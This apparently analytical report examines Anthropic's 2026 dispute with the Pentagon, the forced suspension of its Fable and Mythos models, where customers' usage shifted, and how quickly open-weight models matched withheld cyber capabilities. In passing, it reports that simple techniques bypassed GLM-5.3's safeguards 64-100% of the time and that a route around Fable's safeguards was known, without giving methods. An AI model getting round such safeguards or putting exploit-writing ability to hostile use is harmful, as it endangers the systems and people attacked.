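In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the contract papers, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, partly through Maven, a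 data platform built by Palantir.

### The two refused uses

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic would not allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He therefore wanted the ban to cover some surveillance that is currently legal.

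Anthropic also refused to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Amodei objected that today's models are too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable.

The department demanded that four leading developers let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). It said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions, Fortune (2026) reported. So the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could set limits stricter than the law, and less about what the military planned to do. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, Anthropic's two exceptions had not held back the military's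 adoption of Claude. If so, the refused uses made up little or none of the military's existing work with Claude.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly after the department's deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth as also barring military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

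Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will.

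Winning its lawsuit would not restore Anthropic's contract. Judge Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). A week after her ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### A contract within hours, a migration over seven months

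OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported that xAI had already signed an agreement before the deadline and that Google was close to one. All three had held prototype contracts since the previous summer, so the department didn't have to look for suppliers.

Moving the work took much longer. Sources cited by Capital Brief said Claude remained a key part of the US campaign in Iran after the ban because it was built into Maven. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products in use there.

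Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September and that the Maven work had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reports that the BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The change took a little over seven months, slightly longer than Hegseth had allowed. A router can make the equivalent switch as soon as a request fails, but its customers don't have to install the new model on secret networks first.

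The displacement ratio, D, is close to 1 for this customer when measured by contracts, but it may be lower or higher when measured by use. Michael's 90% was a spoken estimate of how much work had moved, and the military may now use the new models more or less than it used Claude.

Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But that official attributed the difference to features the government's platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents, and was not comparing the models.

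Michael also said the Pentagon should not have relied on a single model, whoever made it. The department now wants several suppliers, so even if Anthropic returned, it would probably recover only part of its former share.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than its $200 million contract. Defence contractors also dropped Claude, although they did not object to its terms. If Anthropic's figure is right, most of its loss came from the government's punishment and only a small part from a customer choosing a more permissive supplier. However, the figure comes from a company suing over the harm, and checking it would also require separating out the effects of the government's June order against Anthropic's top models.

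### Whether rivals accepted similar limits

If OpenAI had agreed to everything Anthropic refused, Anthropic's refusal would have changed only which company supplied the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives extracts from its contract, published on 28 February, and wording added on 2 March after a public backlash.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's first published terms | Added on 2 March |
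|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Any lawful use except two | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance, even where legal | No "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | No change |
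| Intelligence agencies | Lawful foreign intelligence allowed | Allowed under existing law | Agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |

The surveillance terms are the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal influenced a rival. Amodei had used purchased data as his example of surveillance that is legal but should be off limits, and four days later OpenAI announced a clause covering it. Scientific American describes OpenAI's additions as the same guardrails Anthropic had advocated. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department's deal with OpenAI had also appeared to be at risk unless the two sides dealt with the surveillance problem. Few people would have known to look for that gap in OpenAI's contract without the public argument over Anthropic's.

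People disagree about how much the new clause restrains the department. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract really excluded the intelligence agencies, because excluding them would keep OpenAI's tools out of analysis for the war in Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

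OpenAI accepted much weaker limits on weapons than Anthropic had asked for. The clause in its contract applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control, so it forbids little that other rules permit. OpenAI argues that under the contract, today's laws and policies will still apply even if the government later changes them. The published extract gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous systems, but not for the "Department policy" mentioned in the clause on human control.

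OpenAI relies more on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on *edge devices* (computers in the field or inside a weapon), which should make it hard to build them into a drone that must work without a network connection. A model in the cloud could still help choose targets for people or machines elsewhere, as Claude reportedly did in Iran. OpenAI also runs its own safety filters and involves staff with security clearances, but outsiders can't check how well the filters work because they operate on classified networks.

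Some of these limits might have existed without Anthropic's stand. In a contract document obtained by The Intercept, the department sought OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, and that it rejected the wording and the signed version left it out. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer first confirmed the document as the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the department had signed a paper agreeing to a version of that contract on 6 February, three weeks before the blacklisting. If OpenAI's account is correct, it was already resisting some of the department's demands before Anthropic was blacklisted.

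Much less is known about the other two suppliers. The documents released so far on Google and xAI contain no oversight section like the one in OpenAI's amended contract, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks when The Intercept published its report in September. OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. If xAI's agreement has no comparable limits, the department could send Grok any work that OpenAI's filters block, and the limits in OpenAI's contract would matter much less.

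Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have changed one rival's wording on surveillance, and possibly its practice, but there is little sign that it changed the terms on weapons.

### Consumers moving towards Claude

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude, campaigners were urging people to quit ChatGPT. Protesters displayed "killer robots" in front of Capitol Hill on 6 March. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

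Download counts, like other counts of new sign-ups, tend to overstate a movement like this. Uninstall counts can overstate or understate it. Someone who deletes the ChatGPT app may still use ChatGPT in a browser, and someone who cancels a subscription but keeps the app isn't counted. The number of active users is a better guide to lasting change.

Large percentage rises can also come from small numbers. In an invented example, one in 10,000 users deletes an app on a normal day, and a boycott quadruples that rate for a week. The extra deletions come to 0.21% of users, or 2.1 million people for a service with a billion users. If they all joined a rival with 20 million users, the rival would grow by more than 10%. The same event could therefore add substantially to Claude's user base while barely changing ChatGPT's.

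ChatGPT lost market share over the longer term. In June 2026 its share of the AI assistant market fell below 50% for the first time, according to a figure from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in Lrytas' *Istorinis lūžis dirbtinio intelekto rinkoje* (2026). Sunil's *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time* (2026) reports that Gemini and Claude were both gaining users. ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly active users, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026).

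Little of this decline can be attributed to the boycott. About nine months of the year-long fall in Similarweb's estimates of website visits came before the Pentagon deal. Sensor Tower also named Gemini and Grok among the services users were moving to, but Google and xAI had made military agreements of their own, so people who left ChatGPT for those two were probably looking for a better or cheaper assistant. Claude's growth is more consistent with the boycott, but Claude was also attracting users for other reasons, such as its popularity with programmers.

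Payment records could separate these explanations, because they can show when the same person moves from one provider to another. Using US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Egan, Russel and colleagues found that paying customers often switch or cancel (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). A researcher could use such data to check whether the people who cancelled ChatGPT in March 2026 began paying Anthropic, and whether they were still paying it in the autumn. The comparison would miss most of the public, since only 2.9% of consumers in the study's main data paid for any of these services in April 2026.

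New subscribers could plausibly have made up for the lost contract. If Anthropic's $200 million contract ran for two years, as OpenAI's did, it was worth at most $100 million a year. About 417,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in that much. Replacing $2 billion, the least that "billions" could mean, would take more than 8 million subscribers paying that price for a year.

### An unusual customer

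The Pentagon's change of supplier gives no basis for estimating what share of business customers would leave over a similar rule. When a company with thousands of customers restricts a use, the number who leave shows how many cared, but the Pentagon made one decision for its whole organisation. It replaced Claude even for work that Anthropic was willing to do, and it could punish the company in ways that no ordinary buyer can.

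The department's options also depended on the other developers. It had put the same demand to all four companies, and if none had agreed to acceptable terms, it would have had to compromise, use a weaker model or try to compel one of them. After xAI signed early, the department could get elsewhere what Anthropic was withholding. Consumers who valued Anthropic's limits could not replace them as easily, because Anthropic was the only one of the four that had refused the department's terms and lost its place over it. This may have made the limits more attractive to those consumers than if every developer had adopted them.

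## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's top models in June 2026

The Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but everyone else could still buy Claude. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department's use of export controls cut off nearly all customers at once from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned 19 days later. This is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a leading developer withdraws a model, because neither Anthropic nor its customers chose the timing and usage records cover the weeks before and after.

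### What customers lost and what they kept

Anthropic had released Fable widely on 9 June. It was a limited version of Mythos, which few customers could use because of fears about its hacking abilities, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government's directive barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to shut out every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws.

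All the other Claude models remained available. The strongest was Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing software, compared with 80.0% for Fable. Customers who lost access to Anthropic's best model could therefore still use a good one from the same company.

People who lost access to Fable could not immediately turn to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June, OpenAI released it only to about 20 government-approved partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The public got access on 9 July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). The restriction did not take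 GPT-5.6 away from existing users, but it temporarily removed a likely substitute for Fable.

Also on 26 June, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable was available again the next day.

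### Most programmers fell back on Opus

Programmers on GitHub propose code changes by opening *pull requests*, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line to each request naming the model that helped. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used these labels to follow 297 programmers who had tried Fable before the withdrawal. While Fable was available, 82.3% of their Claude-labelled requests named it. While it was withdrawn, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8.

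Those percentages leave out anyone who moved to a rival's tool, because such work carries no Claude label. Hua also counted everything the group opened. Claude-labelled work fell from 16.5% of all their requests in the release days to 6.7% during the suspension. Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough split:

- Fable's share of all requests fell from about 13.6% to almost nothing.
- The share labelled with Claude but not Fable rose from about 2.9% to 6.6%.
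- That rise equals about 27% of what Fable lost.

The other 73% could have been done with Claude but not labelled, with a rival's tool, or by programmers themselves, so it is probably a large overestimate of the share that left Anthropic. Claude-labelled work had been 6.7% of the group's requests before Fable came out, so the suspension only returned it to its earlier level. The release days were also bound to look unusual because Hua selected people who had opened a Fable request on those days.

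The group did not slow down during the suspension. Its members opened an average of 4.8 requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 while it was suspended and 5.2 afterwards. Hua also compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable, and estimated that access to Fable raised the share of requests merged into a project within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), a difference that could be due to chance.

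Merging is a crude test of quality, since more than 90% of pull requests were merged and their authors merged 95% of the sampled ones themselves. But programmers who find the older model good enough have little reason to look for another supplier. The Claude models released in 2025 had mostly taken use from older ones, and this shift reversed when Anthropic withdrew Fable and users went back to older models.

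### Was GLM the winner?

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, groups OpenRouter's daily counts of prompt tokens (the text that customers send to a model) by developer. The table gives the shares of the main companies in the dispute.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
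| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The post's daily figures cast doubt on its conclusion that GLM, an open-weight model family from the Chinese developer Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. From 13 to 15 June, the first three days without Fable, customers sent the existing GLM-5.1 between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, less than its usual 63 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but use was also low on Monday. GLM's use jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Some customers may have tried the new model because they had lost Fable, but the withdrawal alone had not increased GLM's use.

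GLM's use also grew by more than Anthropic's can have fallen. The zeros in the table seem to leave out GLM-5.1. Counting both versions, GLM's weekly use rose from about 0.4 trillion tokens to 2.3 trillion, a gain of 1.9 trillion. Anthropic handled 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June. If it had kept its share from the week of Fable's release, it would have handled 6.6 trillion, so by that measure it lost 1.0 trillion. Measured against its share from the week before the release, it lost 0.5 trillion, though its actual volume had grown since that week. Even if Anthropic lost the full 1.0 trillion, nearly half of GLM's gain must have come from other developers or from new work.

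OpenAI's use also rose, from about 0.8 trillion tokens in the release week to 1.4 trillion at the end of the month, after barely changing the week before. Some of that increase may have come from Fable's users. According to the post, GPT-5.5 used 16,000 tokens and Opus 4.8 used 41,000. If those figures describe comparable tasks, work that moved from Claude to OpenAI would register as less than half as many tokens.

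### What businesses paid for

Open-weight models have a much smaller role when measured by spending. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June on the company's AI Gateway, a router for business software, where open-weight models had 29% of the tokens but less than 4% of the spending. Within four days of its release, Fable had reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's share of spending then fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%.

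If the withdrawal caused the fall in Anthropic's share, OpenAI was the most obvious beneficiary. But Anthropic's share had been about as low in April, before Fable existed. Spending on Anthropic's models can also fall without customers moving to another provider. GLM-5.2 cost roughly a fifth as much as Opus 4.8 and a tenth as much as Fable, which implies that Fable cost about twice as much as Opus. A customer who went back to Opus and did the same amount of work would have paid Anthropic about half as much.

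Anthropic did not lose customers overall. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share stayed almost flat at 39.5%. However, these figures count customers, so they are weak evidence of how much those customers used the models.

*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, from the payments company Slash, shows a much larger swing. Anthropic's share of AI spending on Slash's cards rose from 47.6% in June to 67.9% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 49.9% to 30.0%. This could reflect customers leaving Anthropic and coming back, but a few large bills could also explain it, because total AI spending in the same data fell by 39% from May to June and then more than doubled. Slash's index also implies that spending on OpenAI rose by about a quarter in July, even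 as its share fell.

### The four destinations

| Where Fable's use could go | Best evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Older Anthropic models | Most Claude-labelled requests named Opus 4.8 (Hua) | Probably the main destination; at least 27% of Fable's lost requests, if labelling habits held steady |
| Rival closed models | OpenAI gained on OpenRouter and in spending on Vercel's gateway | Some movement is likely, but its size is unknown |
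| Open-weight models | GLM grew quickly after its new release | Some movement is likely; most of the growth may have other causes |
| No use | Programmers opened as many requests as before (Hua) | Little sign of lost output; some may have worked without AI |

Among the programmers in Hua's data, between 0% and 73% of Fable's lost use could have moved to other AI developers, and the lower part of that range is more plausible. None of these sources covers consumers who used Fable in the Claude app.

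The displacement ratio, D, is even harder to estimate because it counts only what Anthropic lost across all its models. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's use fell by 0.3 trillion tokens between the release week and the last week of June, while everyone else's rose by 3.3 trillion. Dividing the rise by the fall gives a D of about 10, which reflects market growth and cannot measure displacement.

D could be high even if little of Fable's use moved to rivals. Suppose Fable lost 100 units of use, of which 90 went to Opus, nine went to rivals and one stopped. Anthropic lost ten units and rivals gained nine, so D is 0.9, but only 9% of Fable's use went to another developer. Vercel could provide a much better estimate by tracking what teams that used Fable in its first four days did next and comparing them with similar teams that had not tried it.

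### What developers said they would do

Agence France-Presse reported on 9 July that the restrictions had increased interest in open-weight models, especially Chinese ones (*US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Hürriyet Daily News). Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, compared Fable to a drug and said that losing it was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels, the head of Barndoor AI, said that relying on one model makes a product less reliable and that no large company now buys from only one developer. Neither described moving work to an open-weight model.

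The story's only usage figure is the fall in Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share on OpenRouter, from 55% to 33% between January and June. The withdrawal cannot have caused that fall, because the three companies' share was already 33% in the week before Fable's release, according to the blog post. Their share dropped another 3.6 points over the next three weeks, close to the earlier pace of about one point a week.

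Other reporters heard similar intentions. Palazzolo's *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* reports that developers and executives said they felt burned after building on Fable, though it also mentions rising costs. Fortune (2026) reported that many more American companies were discussing open models, and that wanting a fallback was especially common in Europe. But the most capable open models were Chinese, and companies worried that using them could hurt their reputations and that the US might ban their use.

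The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommended that companies consider export controls when buying AI, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. It is unclear how many companies rewrote contracts or approved another supplier as a result.

### Did use return in July?

Daily use of Fable on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its level before the withdrawal, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vercel concludes that "the customers were different", but the original customers may not have left. If 100 teams tried Fable in its four days in June and 1,000 used it in July, nine in ten would be new even if every original team had come back.

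Hua's programmers only partly returned to Fable. In the first two weeks of July, 26.9% of their Claude-labelled requests named Fable, down from 82.3% before the withdrawal. About a third of the July requests named no model, mostly because of one programmer's custom label. Fable's share of the rest was about 41%, half its earlier level. Subscribers could also use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and Anthropic had released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June.

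Businesses seem to have found Fable too expensive. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that a month after Fable's return, it made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much as Fable, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's July figures, as quoted by Willison (2026), show businesses spending 3.5 times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable. After 19 days with Opus, some users may have decided that Fable was not worth the extra money. If so, Fable lost their use permanently, but much of it stayed with Anthropic.

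There is little sign that the withdrawal made firms add a second supplier. In Ramp's data, the share of AI-buying businesses that also pay for platforms serving many models rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July, with no clear acceleration. Of the businesses on those platforms in June, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic directly, so few were replacing the large American developers altogether. Among software companies and start-ups in Slash's data, the share that spent substantially on both OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 26.8% in June to 15.4% in July.

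Many of the heaviest users already had alternatives. According to Vercel, most apps on its gateway that made at least a million requests were using 11 or more models in May. Counting new suppliers would miss any of these customers who switched to a model they already used.

### Other causes of switching

Use of open-weight models kept growing after Fable came back. On Vercel's gateway, they reached 36% of tokens in July, and their share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%. Z.ai and Moonshot accounted for more than 90% of the growth in spending share, mostly through GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Vercel found that Kimi K3 mostly attracted new work and took little from Moonshot's older models, though this does not rule out switching from other developers.

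Price was another reason to switch. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable, according to Fortune. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) linked the surge in Chinese models to customers' efforts to cut costs. By September, the average price American businesses paid per token had fallen about 41% from its March peak, according to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026). Part of that fall came from customers choosing cheaper models, so it is both a result and a cause of switching.

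The limits on GPT-5.6 probably reduced switching to OpenAI, because its newest model did not reach the public until Fable was already back. But they also gave customers a reason to distrust every American developer, which would favour models that no government can recall.

### How a voluntary pause would differ

Anthropic's customers had no warning on 12 June. If a company announced a withdrawal in advance, its customers would have time to test replacements, and its rivals would have time to prepare offers, as Chinese developers did before OpenAI closed its API to China. More use might then move on the first day. If the company also gave a date for the model's return, customers with less urgent work could plan to wait.

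If a company withdrew a model by choice, customers would also know that the company was responsible. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, online anger at the government peaked on the day of the order, and by 2 July anger at Anthropic's usage caps and billing had overtaken it. After a voluntary withdrawal, customers could be angry at the company from the start, although some might respect the decision, as some people did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

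In June the government was also restricting OpenAI. If a developer paused alone, its rivals would normally be unrestricted, and one could release its best model the same week. More AI use would then probably move to closed rivals than did in June.

How much use moved would also depend on what the company withdrew. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and the research firm Forrester expected limited direct losses because businesses had not had time to build much around it. Withdrawing a model that customers had relied on for a year would disrupt far more work, and withdrawing the older models too would leave customers without an Opus model to fall back on.

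## Withheld cyber capabilities and how soon others matched them

Nobody has yet used a capability that a developer withholds, so the relevant measure is the capability lag, or how long rivals take to match that capability.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model. It initially released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and misleading articles. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own replica about six months after the announcement. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, so the delay may have prevented very little.

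### Who received Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It could also write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the ability to write exploits as one of the company's main reasons for limiting access.

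At launch, Anthropic gave the model to eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The organisations with access were to find and fix flaws in their own software and in shared open-source code before attackers had a similar model.

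Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools, so only a tiny fraction of defenders had direct access. Others could still benefit when a partner fixed software they also used.

The restriction soon covered only the hacking ability. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the model's other abilities on general sale in Fable 5 and kept Mythos 5, the version without safeguards, for vetted organisations. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals. These limits on access did not stop Anthropic from developing stronger models, as a training pause would have.

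### When others caught up

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, was about as capable as an early version of that model. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better at writing exploits. Some people had concluded that the two companies' models were equally capable because they compared GPT-5.5 with the early version, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

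When a rival matches a withheld cyber capability in a closed model, attackers do not necessarily gain access to it. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its most capable security models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Once a developer releases a model's weights, however, it can no longer choose who uses the model.

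Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come near Mythos. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would delay publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The table gives the results Baptista and Chen of Reuters report for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (identifying and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
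| ExploitBench (turning flaws into exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Exploit tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym in April, so an open-weight developer matched it on that test in a little over four months. But Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated, because the best models are close to the highest score its flawed questions allow. On the harder tests, GLM-5.3 was well behind and gained less from extra time than Mythos 5 did.

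Anthropic nevertheless treated GLM-5.3 as the end of the head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule, the weights came out about 143 days (4.7 months) after Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and one such model arrived about three months later.

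### How to estimate the lag

To estimate the capability lag of an open-weight model, researchers take three steps:

1. They put the scores of open and closed models on one scale.
2. They find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one.
3. They count the time between the two models' dates.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had first reached on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so it took 64 days to catch up. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so open-weight users were by then 93 days, or about three months, behind.

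Putting different tests on one scale is harder than counting days. Epoch AI's general index, on which it based its cybersecurity index, gives each model an ability *A* and each test a difficulty *d* and a steepness *k*. It then finds the values that best fit the observed scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − d)))

If k is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A model two units better scores 88%, and one four units better scores 98%. A two-unit improvement therefore adds 38 points in the middle of the scale but only 10 near the top, so two models can score almost the same on an easy test and very differently on a hard one.

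In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on its own set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the June predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking. In 2025, its estimates of the gap had ranged from 6 to 10 months.

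### Why the estimates differ

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is about twice Raschka's general figure.

The two estimates concern different open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after Epoch AI published its estimate, and the general lag shrank with that release. Moonshot had deliberately weakened the model's hacking skills, so its general score overstates how close it is to the leading models in cybersecurity.

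They may also measure the lag from different models. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, which excludes Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI's June index included it. If Mythos Preview would have matched the general score that Fable 5 reached when it went on sale on 9 June, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement would add 63 days to the lag of any open-weight model at that level. For a capability that a developer withholds, the earlier date is the right one to use, because the defenders' head start begins when they receive the model.

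Progress in cybersecurity has also been uneven. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. An open-weight developer improving at a steady pace needs longer to catch up after such a jump. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before the jump, and warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match that jump.

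Hacking ability sometimes takes less time to match than general ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 but similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind in general ability and four months behind in cybersecurity.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Skills | Lag |
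|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months |
| Raschka, on 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

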